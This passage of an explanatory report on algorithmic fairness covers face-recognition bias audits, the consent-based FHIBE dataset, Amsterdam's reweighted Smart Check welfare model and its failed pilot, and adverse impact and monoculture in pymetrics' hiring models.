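| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The first three companies' overall error also fell, by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, so accuracy improved for darker-skinned women without falling overall. Rolf and colleagues say companies responded to the audit by collecting more data on the groups their programs had served badly. But the audits measured only the programs' outputs, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from new data and how much from new models. Amazon and Kairos, which weren't named in the first audit, still had high error rates. This suggests that being named pushed the others to act, although nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's earlier rates on this test.

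### Gaps in current face recognition

Guessing someone's sex from a photograph is a different task from recognising who they are, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. Most recognition algorithms have also shown some bias in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that the two kinds of error tend to have different causes. False negatives, in which the software fails to match two pictures of the same person, depend heavily on photography. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height can catch very tall or short people at a bad angle. Better cameras and lighting would address these problems. False positives, in which the software matches two different people, occur even with excellent pictures. They are more common in groups whose members the software scores as more similar to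 one another, which can happen when it was trained on too few images of the group.

Some gaps between groups are still large. *Face Recognition*, a presentation by a NIST scientist (Grother, 2026), gives results for one algorithm with a single worldwide threshold. Among men aged 20 to 35, it falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of different people from Poland, 1 in 1,600 from Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 from Ghana, about 15 times the rate for Poland. In another example, database searches falsely matched about 1 in 16 East Asian women, compared with 1 in 1,300 East European men.

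These examples show how large a gap can be, not what is typical, and the top-ranked algorithms do much better. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that demographic gaps in software that estimates age from a face were also shrinking as companies submitted new algorithms to NIST. Buyers therefore need results for the specific product and threshold they will use.

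### A dataset collected with consent

Developers have often collected pictures of faces from the internet without asking the people in them. In November 2025 Sony AI released an alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), described in *Nature*. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*).

Sony considered ten data-collection companies, gave six a trial and hired four to recruit participants. These companies had to obtain informed consent and pay participants at least their local minimum wage. Participants submitted their own photographs and reported their age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. They had to be adults and pass a short English test. Residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions and four US states, including Illinois, could not take part.

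Sony aimed for equal numbers of people in 50 groups in FHIBE, defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but younger people and those of African or Asian ancestry are over-represented, while older people and those with lighter skin are under-represented. Even an equal split would have put only about 40 people in each group. If a program made errors on 10% of them, the margin of error for that rate would be about 9 percentage points either way. FHIBE can therefore reveal large differences in error rates between these groups, but detecting small differences requires combining them into broader groups.

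A dataset's detailed annotations can help explain why a model is less accurate for some groups. The Nature paper *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* reported that some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and linked this to the greater variety of hairstyles among them. Developers can then look for pictures with more hairstyles instead of simply adding more pictures of women.

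FHIBE is free, and companies may use it to test commercial products. Its terms forbid using it to train AI, except for methods that detect or reduce bias. A developer can therefore use it to learn that a face-recognition model needs better training data, but must find those data elsewhere.

### The risks of collecting data about people

In 2019, IBM tried to make face recognition fairer by supplying more representative training data. Its Diversity in Faces dataset contained about a million Flickr photographs, annotated with details such as skin colour and facial measurements. The photographers had chosen licences that allowed reuse, but these didn't provide the consent of the people pictured, whose faces were being used to improve a technology that could identify them. NBC News reported that many of those involved had no idea their photographs were being used. In 2020, Illinois residents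 sued IBM under a state law that requires companies to get consent before collecting facial measurements.

Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that collecting demographic data can harm the people it is supposed to help. Organisations may use the data for new purposes. For example, the US government built a tool called PATTERN to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending, then used it to help decide who could move to home confinement during the Covid-19 pandemic. Government agencies can also obtain data from companies, which is dangerous for people at risk of deportation. The Dutch tax authority misused such data when it scored parents by nationality and kept records it should have deleted.

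Sorting people into groups also causes problems. Asking them directly gives the most accurate answers, but many decline. Having someone else label them gives more complete data but more mistakes. Software can guess a person's race from their surname and postcode, but a common American method offers only six categories, one of which combines Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. A form with only two gender options misclassifies anyone who fits neither. NIST approximates ethnicity by country of birth, so a woman born in Poland to Vietnamese parents would count as East European.

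Supporters of collecting demographic data reply that bias is very hard to detect without it. Obermeyer and colleagues needed the hospital's records of patients' race to show that the health-care algorithm underrated black patients' needs. Andrus and Villeneuve accept this point, and add that missing racial data hid how severely Covid-19 was affecting black, Indigenous and Latino Americans. They want organisations that collect such data to agree on a specific, limited use with the people concerned, and to let those people help decide what counts as unfair.

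The reply is stronger for testing a system than for building one, because a test needs far fewer people. With about 400 applicants from each of two groups, an employer would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%. The employer could ask volunteers which group they belong to and have an outside auditor hold their answers, although volunteers may differ from other applicants. European law can also allow the use of sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions.

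### Accurate systems can still discriminate

A company can also use fairness testing to avoid asking whether it should use a system at all. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* makes this point about risk scores for people awaiting trial. Most of the debate concerns whether the scores are biased, but jailing someone because of a statistical prediction may be wrong even if the scores are unbiased. In such cases, collecting demographic data can distract from the larger problem.

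Face recognition raises the same issue. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used it to look for suspected shoplifters, and staff confronted innocent customers, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods. They searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Federal regulators banned the chain from using the technology in its stores for five years, noting that false matches were more common in stores serving mostly black and Asian communities. Even if better training data had made the software equally accurate for everyone, a chain that installed cameras only in those stores would still have wrongly accused mostly black and Asian customers.

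Greater accuracy would prevent some false accusations and wrongful arrests, but it also makes deliberate surveillance easier. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself in a database of 12 million other people, and current algorithms found it using a profile photograph taken ten years later. Such a system would be more useful to a government that wanted to track an ethnic minority if the system's developers had first collected enough photographs of that minority.

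## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam built a welfare model called Smart Check, found that it was biased, reweighted its training data to correct the bias, and ran it on live applications. Researchers usually test reweighting on old datasets, where mistakes affect nobody. Outsiders can follow most of the steps Amsterdam took because the city gave journalists its code, documents and test results. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent researchers have evaluated public-sector AI systems in use.

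### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, sometimes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

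Amsterdam wanted a model to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases they opened. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

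Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier benefits. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a score. The model labelled an application "investigation worthy" if it scored above 0.56. One employee then checked whether the case needed investigating, another investigated it and a third made the final decision, according to the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*.

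The training labels came from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The training data also differed greatly from the applications the model would screen. More than 50% of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. Anyone whom no caseworker had ever found suspicious would be missing from the data.

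### One model, biased in opposite directions

Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom that had investigated Rotterdam's model, published these figures for the first version of Smart Check:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (share flagged) | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
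| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

The model's flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants than for non-Dutch applicants, which suggests that it was biased against Dutch people. But among applicants who had done nothing wrong, it flagged 44% of those who were not Dutch and 26% of those who were, which suggests that it was biased against non-Dutch people.

Both can be true because the groups' recorded base rates differed. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of each group that did not need investigating, about 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch ones. Of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, then, about 60 were labelled investigation worthy. The model correctly flagged 35 of them and wrongly flagged 18 others. Of every 100 Dutch applicants, 47 were labelled investigation worthy, and the model correctly flagged 21 of them and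 wrongly flagged 14 others.

These base rates are accurate only if the labels are. If investigators were stricter with non-Dutch applicants, some flags counted as correct would have counted as mistakes had the applicant been Dutch. If this were true of about 3 of the 35 correct flags, the false discovery rate would be the same for both groups, and the only evidence of bias against Dutch applicants would disappear.

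The city chose to equalise the false positive share. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation does harm, so each group should bear an equal part of that burden. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it mainly measured the model's efficiency. The false positive share was also easier to calculate, because the city only had to investigate the people the model flagged. The false positive rate also depends on how many of the people not flagged had done nothing wrong, and for those people the city had only the caseworkers' ordinary judgement.

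However, an equal false positive share doesn't give innocent people in each group an equal chance of avoiding a flag. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants were labelled innocent. Equality between groups also doesn't show how many people are harmed. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, so innocent applicants were treated equally, but all of them were investigated.

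Meeting any of these measures does not make a system lawful either. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) notes that lawyers and data scientists often don't know how far such measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

### Correcting the data

The city first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

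The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before replacing people with a model. Unlike the model, the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The developers knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't remove the bias, so they reweighted the training data by nationality:

| | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
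|---|---|---|
| Investigation worthy | Counts for more | Counts for less |
| Not investigation worthy | Counts for less | Counts for more |

This reweighting weakens the link between non-Western nationality and the label, as Kamiran and Calders' formula does. But nationality wasn't an input to Smart Check, so the weights could affect its scores only through the 15 features. If many non-Western applicants had lived at several addresses, for example, reweighting would make having many addresses look less suspicious for everyone, and the model would rely more on other features, such as assets. People who looked suspicious on those features could then get higher scores, whatever their nationality.

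Reweighting may also have worsened the model's bias against parents. The first model had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap grew after reweighting. The city later said that its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

Reweighting worked on the measure the city had chosen. The false positive share became almost equal for Western and non-Western nationalities, and Dutch and non-Dutch applicants became equally likely to be wrongly flagged. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. The city told the public in the Algorithm Register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

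### Does fixing one measure always worsen another?

The gap in false discovery rates grew substantially after reweighting. When base rates differ, an imperfect model can't satisfy every fairness measure at once, but several gaps can still shrink together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it compares reducing bias to whack-a-mole, in which reducing it on one measure "will always result in increased bias according to another definition".

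Smart Check's figures can show this. Suppose a better model made half as many mistakes of each kind in each group, with the same base rates.

| Gap between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants | First model | With half the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 points | 15.6 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 1.1 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.0 points |

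All four gaps shrink, although none of them disappears.

Reweighting is more likely to involve a trade-off than better features or labels, because it adds no new information. If it makes the model flag fewer non-Dutch applicants, the selection rates and false positive rates of the two groups move closer together. But the non-Dutch applicants still flagged would be those with the strongest evidence against them, so their false discovery rate, which was already lower, would probably fall further and widen the gap on that measure. Three measures would improve and one would get worse, which the city could reasonably accept if it had decided which kind of mistake mattered most.

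### The pilot

According to Lighthouse Reports, Smart Check screened all incoming applications from June to August 2023, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The city's own pages say the pilot began in April. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications.

Smart Check's biases were now mostly the opposite of the first model's. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and applicants with children than those without. Its biases on sex and nationality were the same as the caseworkers'.

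The model also failed at its main purpose, which was to reduce the number of investigations. It increased them, and investigators were hardly any more likely to find a problem in the cases it selected than in those caseworkers chose.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It says the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. It gives no figures for this, whereas Lighthouse Reports published the results behind its less favourable account of performance, which is therefore better supported. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications separately during the pilot. Without that check, the city could not have compared the model with its staff on the same applicants.

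### Why the gaps reversed

Chance could account for some of the reversal. If the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, or 98 women compared with 80 men. The significance test used for the four-fifths rule would then give a z of 1.4, below the usual cut-off of 1.96. If the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative gap would give a z of 2.1, just above the cut-off. The test requires only the size of each group and the number of people wrongly flagged, so the published tables of results are enough to run it.

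Those tables also help to explain the rise in investigations. In the pilot, false positives were much more common relative to false negatives than before, which Lighthouse Reports takes as a sign that the threshold was too low. The unusual training data would have this effect. Suppose that half of the training cases were investigation worthy, but only 7% of real applications are, and that the two kinds of case otherwise look the same in both. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. Correcting for the lower base rate gives:

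1.27 × (0.07/0.93) = 0.096

These odds equal a probability of about 9%, so the model would have sent investigators people with a 91% chance of being innocent. The city could have corrected this by raising the threshold. But a threshold that is too low for everyone doesn't explain why the errors shifted from one group to another.

The weights may have been wrong for the people who applied in 2023. If non-Western applicants were more often worth investigating in the old files but not among the new applicants, weights designed to cancel the old difference would overcorrect and make the model flag too many Western applicants. Inconsistent labels could produce a similar pattern. Before the pilot, experts re-examined flags to decide which were mistakes, and their decisions had no consequences. During the pilot, that decision was part of a live investigation. If investigators judged some groups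 more strictly in one setting than in the other, the measured bias would change even if the model and the applicants stayed the same.

The published data can't separate these two explanations. The city supplied results for eight groupings, based on sex, age, citizenship and parenthood, in each of three datasets, with and without reweighting. These results show how much reweighting changed each gap, but telling a change in the applicants from a change in the labels would require individual records and an independent check of the decisions.

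*Random Sample as a Pre-pilot Evaluation of Benefits and Risks for AI* (Vethman, Schaaphok et al., 2024) recommends that, before a pilot, an organisation investigate people chosen at random and then check which of them the model and the caseworkers would have picked. This could have helped Amsterdam, because it would show how common problems really are in each group and allow a fair comparison of the model with the staff. The paper's example uses 100 random inspections, which would be far too few for Amsterdam, since a base rate of 7% means they would find only about seven problems. Even 1,000 inspections would find only about 70, and would mean investigating about 930 innocent people.

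Lighthouse Reports acknowledges weaknesses in its analysis. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but they had to trust the city. More worryingly, the city couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data. The city's results for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same.

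Few cities would have allowed even this much scrutiny. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) asked the country's ten largest municipalities for their assessments of the algorithms they use. Eight missed the legal deadline for deciding on the request.

### The objection to the project itself

Some of Smart Check's critics would have opposed it even if it had passed every test. The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates, advised the city on welfare policy. In March 2022 it told the city to stop the project.

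The Participation Council objected to particular features, such as year of birth, and the city removed age and other variables in response. But the council's main objection was that the project infringed people's fundamental rights for too little benefit. It estimated that about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the city would be processing everyone's personal data to find a few offenders. That estimate roughly fits the city's own figures, since caseworkers flagged about 7% of people and more than half of investigations found nothing. Members also worried that the city was using algorithms on residents without enough transparency or democratic control.

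Hans de Zwart, a former director of Bits of Freedom who advised the city, thought that reweighting could not solve the problem. A model that was fair to migrants overall might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and the city would struggle to detect this. The published results don't show whether this happened because they cover sex and nationality only separately. In November 2023 he advised the city to end the project, arguing that it risked automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. He asked why the city didn't instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. If that system made a mistake, someone might receive an unnecessary letter instead of being investigated.

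Balayn and Gürses (2021) make a broader version of this argument in *Beyond Debiasing*, a report commissioned by the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi). De-biasing treats discrimination as a fault in a system's data or outputs, and leaves the people who build the system to decide what counts as discrimination, which groups to protect and when a gap between groups is small enough. Balayn and Gürses argue that this turns political questions into design questions, and that nobody then asks whether the system should exist or who should control it. They still accept de-biasing for the narrow uses that suit it. EDRi's summary of the report, *If AI is the problem, is debiasing the solution?*, adds that some systems should not be used however well they perform.

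Much of this fits Amsterdam. City staff chose to measure fairness by the false positive share, and corrected the data for nationality but not for sex or parenthood. Elected councillors heard about the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council instead of asking it to decide. Balayn and Gürses' concern about commercial companies applies less, since the city built Smart Check itself and elected politicians could end it.

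### The city's reply

In a letter to the city's auditors, Amsterdam's executive defended the use of algorithms in general (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). It acknowledged the risk of bias but called a ban undesirable and unnecessary. It argued that a well-designed algorithm can be more objective than a caseworker, and that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in algorithms.

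Amsterdam found that its caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals only because it was building Smart Check, a model to replace them. Members of the Participation Council said they had always considered the existing system discriminatory. Amnesty International (2023) is probably right that it is almost impossible to build an algorithm free of bias, but the same is true of a department of caseworkers, so an objection to biased selection applies to both.

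The reply is weaker against the objection about purpose. A fairer way of choosing whom to investigate doesn't show that the investigations are justified, or that the people subject to them had enough say. The city took the Participation Council's advice on which variables to use but rejected its advice to stop. According to Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), the city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation found that the arrangement wasn't working properly.

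The city's best defence is that it measured the bias in Smart Check before and during the pilot and acted on the results, stopping within months. In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used its model for years while families fell into debt. Paul de Koning, who managed the Amsterdam pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model, but admitted that the city could not say for certain that it did not discriminate. The responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project in November 2023, and the city council endorsed his decision the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

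This defence doesn't show that reweighting made the model safe to use, and the tests could not protect applicants whom the pilot had already wrongly sent for investigation. But without the tests, the city might have relied on the encouraging pre-pilot results and kept using the model.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that ending the project was also a decision to return to the caseworkers' biased process. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but, as of June 2025, had postponed it several times.

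## A hiring vendor's de-biased models across 156 employers

The hiring vendor pymetrics built hundreds of models, tried to remove adverse impact from each before use, and screened job applicants with them. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records for December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, in industries including finance, manufacturing and warehousing. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

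### From games to a recommendation

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that nobody wins or loses. Software turned how each person played into numerical features. One game, Balloons, produced 13 of them.

Each model learned to distinguish an employer's current staff in a particular job from other players. The staff were usually 50 to 100 of the employer's best performers.

Outside auditors published detailed results for one such model. Its AUC was 0.72, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen employee above a randomly chosen outsider 72% of the time.

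Positions attracted an average of 2,404 applications, and the models marked about 42% of applications "do not recommend". Bommasani and colleagues treat that label as a rejection because recruiters are unlikely to read so many applications. The assumption is reasonable, but they did not see the employers' final decisions.

### Constraining the model instead of changing the data

If an employer's best-rated staff were mostly white men, a model trained on them could learn to favour the way white men play the assessment games. To address this, Pymetrics restricted which models it would accept and left the training examples and their labels unchanged.

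*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes the process. Pymetrics kept a separate "bias group" for each model, usually more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, with equal numbers from each category. It trained a model on each of many combinations of features and compared selection rates across the race and sex categories, looking for the combination that predicted well with the least bias. The final model needed an impact ratio of at least 0.8 both when it selected the top half of players and when it selected the top 30%. If no model qualified, pymetrics could ask the employer to reconsider which employees to use as examples, or deploy nothing.

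Suppose a model using every feature selects 60% of white players and 45% of black players, an impact ratio of 0.75. Much of the gap comes from one measure of reaction time. Without that measure, the model selects 56% and 48%, so the ratio rises to 0.86 and the model passes, though its predictions may be slightly worse.

Pymetrics called this testing after training, but the test guided the search for a model, so it worked as a constraint on training. It was more practical than reweighting, which would have required the race and sex of every employee in the training data. Employers may be unwilling to share that information, and with only 50 employees, some weights would depend on one or two people. The constraint also applied to the finished model's selection rates, whereas reweighting equalises rates in the training data and can leave the model's rates unequal.

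However, the constraint did not correct any prejudice in the labels. If managers had underrated good black employees, the model would still have learned to select people like those the managers preferred. The constraint only required the model to select enough people from each group, so a model that selected black players at 81% of the white rate would have passed.

### The audit that pymetrics funded

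In the summer of 2020, researchers from Northeastern University examined the code from seven completed projects. They tried to trick the system with invented employee data, such as a set with too many white men. Each time, the system either failed to produce a usable model or found one that passed the test. Staff could have skipped the test, but a colleague had to review a checklist of more than 100 questions before each model's release.

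*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the fuller report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, found that black players tended to have more missing game data. Pymetrics filled the gaps with the median for all players, which could misrepresent a group that played differently. The auditors retested one model using six other methods, and it still passed at the thresholds pymetrics used.

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had implemented its fairness test correctly. Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university before it saw the results, and four of its employees co-authored the published paper. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* described the audit as much more thorough than one commissioned by HireVue, a rival vendor. The HireVue audit covered only the documents for a single assessment. The Brookings report also warned that auditors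 who depend on income from the companies they audit have a reason to be lenient.

A more important limitation was that the auditors had agreed not to examine whether the games predicted job performance, whether the models disadvantaged combined groups such as black women, or how the models treated real applicants after launch.

### Pooled results and separate jobs

Bommasani and colleagues had the data to examine real applicants. Pymetrics's own researchers had previously pooled results from many jobs and found no gap large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. Pooling the new data produced the same result. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from black people. The impact ratio for black applicants was 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

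But people apply for particular jobs, and pooling can hide what happens in each. In this invented example, one vendor screens applicants for two jobs:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

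Both gaps are statistically significant, but they cancel out in the total. A black applicant rejected for the finance job gains nothing when the vendor favors other black applicants at the warehouse.

The researchers then tested each position separately, leaving out those with too few applicants who had stated their race.

| Group | Positions tested | With adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests | Share of the group's applications that went to these positions |
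|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% | 25.87% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 1.56% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.82% |

The correction is needed because some of several hundred tests will look significant by luck. The method used here, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the tests from the strongest evidence to the weakest. It then finds the last test in the ranking whose p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups had equal chances) is no higher than:

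0.05 × rank / number of tests

That test and all those ranked above it count as significant. For example, if the last such test were the 100th of 772, its p-value could be no higher than 0.0065, a cutoff much stricter than the usual 0.05. The method keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to about 5%.

Only 82 positions had adverse impact on black applicants after correction, but some were very popular, so together they received 26% of black applicants' applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes this as 26% of black applicants, but 30.7% of black applicants applied for at least one of these positions. If the models had recommended black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward.

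The pooled figures probably looked acceptable mainly because the many positions with small gaps diluted the effect of those with large ones. Large gaps in opposite directions, as in the invented example, probably mattered less, since only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants after correction.

Pymetrics had already told its staff, in an internal guide quoted by Wilson and colleagues, to calculate impact ratios separately for each position and location. New York City's guidance for audits of hiring software, by contrast, appears to let vendors merge data from several employers.

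Combining race and sex made the results look worse. Black women sent 43.8% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on black women, and the equivalent figure for black men was 35.4%. Part of the increase may come from the method, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest of eight rates instead of the highest of four, and the highest of eight is likely to be higher.

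These figures have large gaps, since only about 40% of applicants stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues could not test positions with too little data, so they expect the true amount of adverse impact to be higher. But people who don't state their race may fare differently from those who do. Many applicants were in other countries, where the US four-fifths rule has no legal force.

In the United States, adverse impact does not prove that an employer broke the law, because a job-related test can be lawful unless a less discriminatory alternative would work as well. The researchers had no measure of job performance, so they could not say whether the models chose good employees or whether fairer models would have done as well. The records also end in 2022 and concern games, so the rates may not apply to the language models that employers now use to read résumés.

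### Why a model can pass the test and fail in use

Pymetrics tested its models on past players, who may differ from the people applying for a particular job. It matched the players to applicants by language, type of device and sometimes region, but other differences could remain. Suppose a model favours risk-takers, and black and white players in the database are equally willing to take risks. If a bank finds most of its white applicants through a trading competition and most of its black applicants through accountancy courses, the model may recommend a larger share of the white applicants, a gap the earlier test would not have shown.

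The impact ratio also depends on how many people pass. Suppose white applicants score a fifth of a standard deviation higher on average than black applicants, and both groups' scores follow a bell curve. If the threshold is midway between the two averages, 54% of white applicants and 46% of black applicants pass, a ratio of 0.85. If everyone who applies for a particular job scores lower, so that only 21% of white applicants pass, about 16% of black applicants pass and the ratio falls to 0.75, although the gap between the average scores has not changed.

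Luck in the original test is another possible cause. The search compared many models on the same bias group, so it could select one that happened to look fair on those players. With about 2,000 people from each racial group and roughly half of them passing, the impact ratio would have a margin of error of about 0.05, so a model with a true ratio of 0.78 could easily score 0.81.

Pymetrics said it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. Wilson and colleagues considered this a reasonable safeguard but did not audit it. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics had developed each model, so their results don't show which of these explanations is right.

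Changing the training data would not have avoided the problem. Amsterdam's reweighted model also looked fair on old applications and then showed new biases in its pilot. Whichever method developers use, they need to test the model again on the people it screens.

### Rejected by every employer

When many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms, known as algorithmic monoculture, one person may be rejected repeatedly for the same reason. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that pymetrics had used for more than one employer. Someone who applied to two employers with the same model would get the same score from both, although few applicants in the data applied to such a pair. More often, different models scored the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days.

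Most people applied for only one position, but more than 500,000 applied for several. Among those who applied for four, 10% received no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied for ten. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten, so that 4% is about 21 people.

To judge whether these rates are high, the researchers calculated how often people would be rejected everywhere if each decision were independent of the others. For k positions with selection rates s₁ to sₖ, the probability is:

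P(rejected by all) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

If every position independently rejected 42% of applicants, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would about 0.02% of those who applied to ten. The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate and found that people were rejected everywhere they applied more often than independence would predict, however many applications they made.

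This shows that rejections were concentrated on some people, but not that the shared vendor caused this. Employers who judged applicants separately and accurately would also tend to reject the same unsuitable people. The researchers compared the pymetrics data with an earlier experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. Among applicants with four applications, 28.9% got no response from any employer, compared with a predicted 33.3%.

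The comparison is limited because Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that might make separate employers agree. Real applicants differ much more. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they could not tell how many of those rejected everywhere would have been good at the jobs.

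They also asked pymetrics to run 495 models on a random sample of applicants. Of the 939 people with usable results, none was rejected by every model, and the least successful still got 52 recommendations. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers then simulated people applying for a random selection of positions that attracted applicants similar to them. It took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation would only have passed an applicant on to a recruiter.

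In *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports a warning from Kathleen Creel, one of the researchers, that a dominant vendor's quirks can spread across a whole sector. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

### Is a single algorithm worse than many?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that monoculture does not necessarily shut more people out of work. Suppose two firms have one vacancy each, and Ana, Ben and Cal apply to both. If the firms share an algorithm that ranks them in that order, the first firm hires Ana and the second hires Ben. If the second firm has its own algorithm, which prefers Cal to Ben, it hires Cal. Either way, one person is left jobless. Sharing an algorithm can change who is unemployed, but not how many people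 are, as long as the number of jobs stays the same.

Monoculture could still be worse for a particular group. If every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group or other, using only one will exclude that whole group, whereas using several might give each group a chance somewhere. But several algorithms can also together exclude a whole group, even if none ranks all its members last, so Hedden and Raghavan think it is unclear which arrangement is riskier. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when it comes from one algorithm. The pymetrics study supports this, since it found patterns in one company's records that would have been very hard to find across 156 separate hiring departments.

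Their argument is less reassuring about repeated rejection. They say the same people won't miss out year after year because any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work. But pymetrics's models scored only game results, so an applicant who gained a qualification would get the same score from the same model for up to 330 days. They also assume that everyone applies to every firm and that algorithms make the final decisions, neither of which was true of pymetrics's clients. And they give no reason to dismiss the adverse impact in individual positions, which would matter even if each employer had a different vendor.

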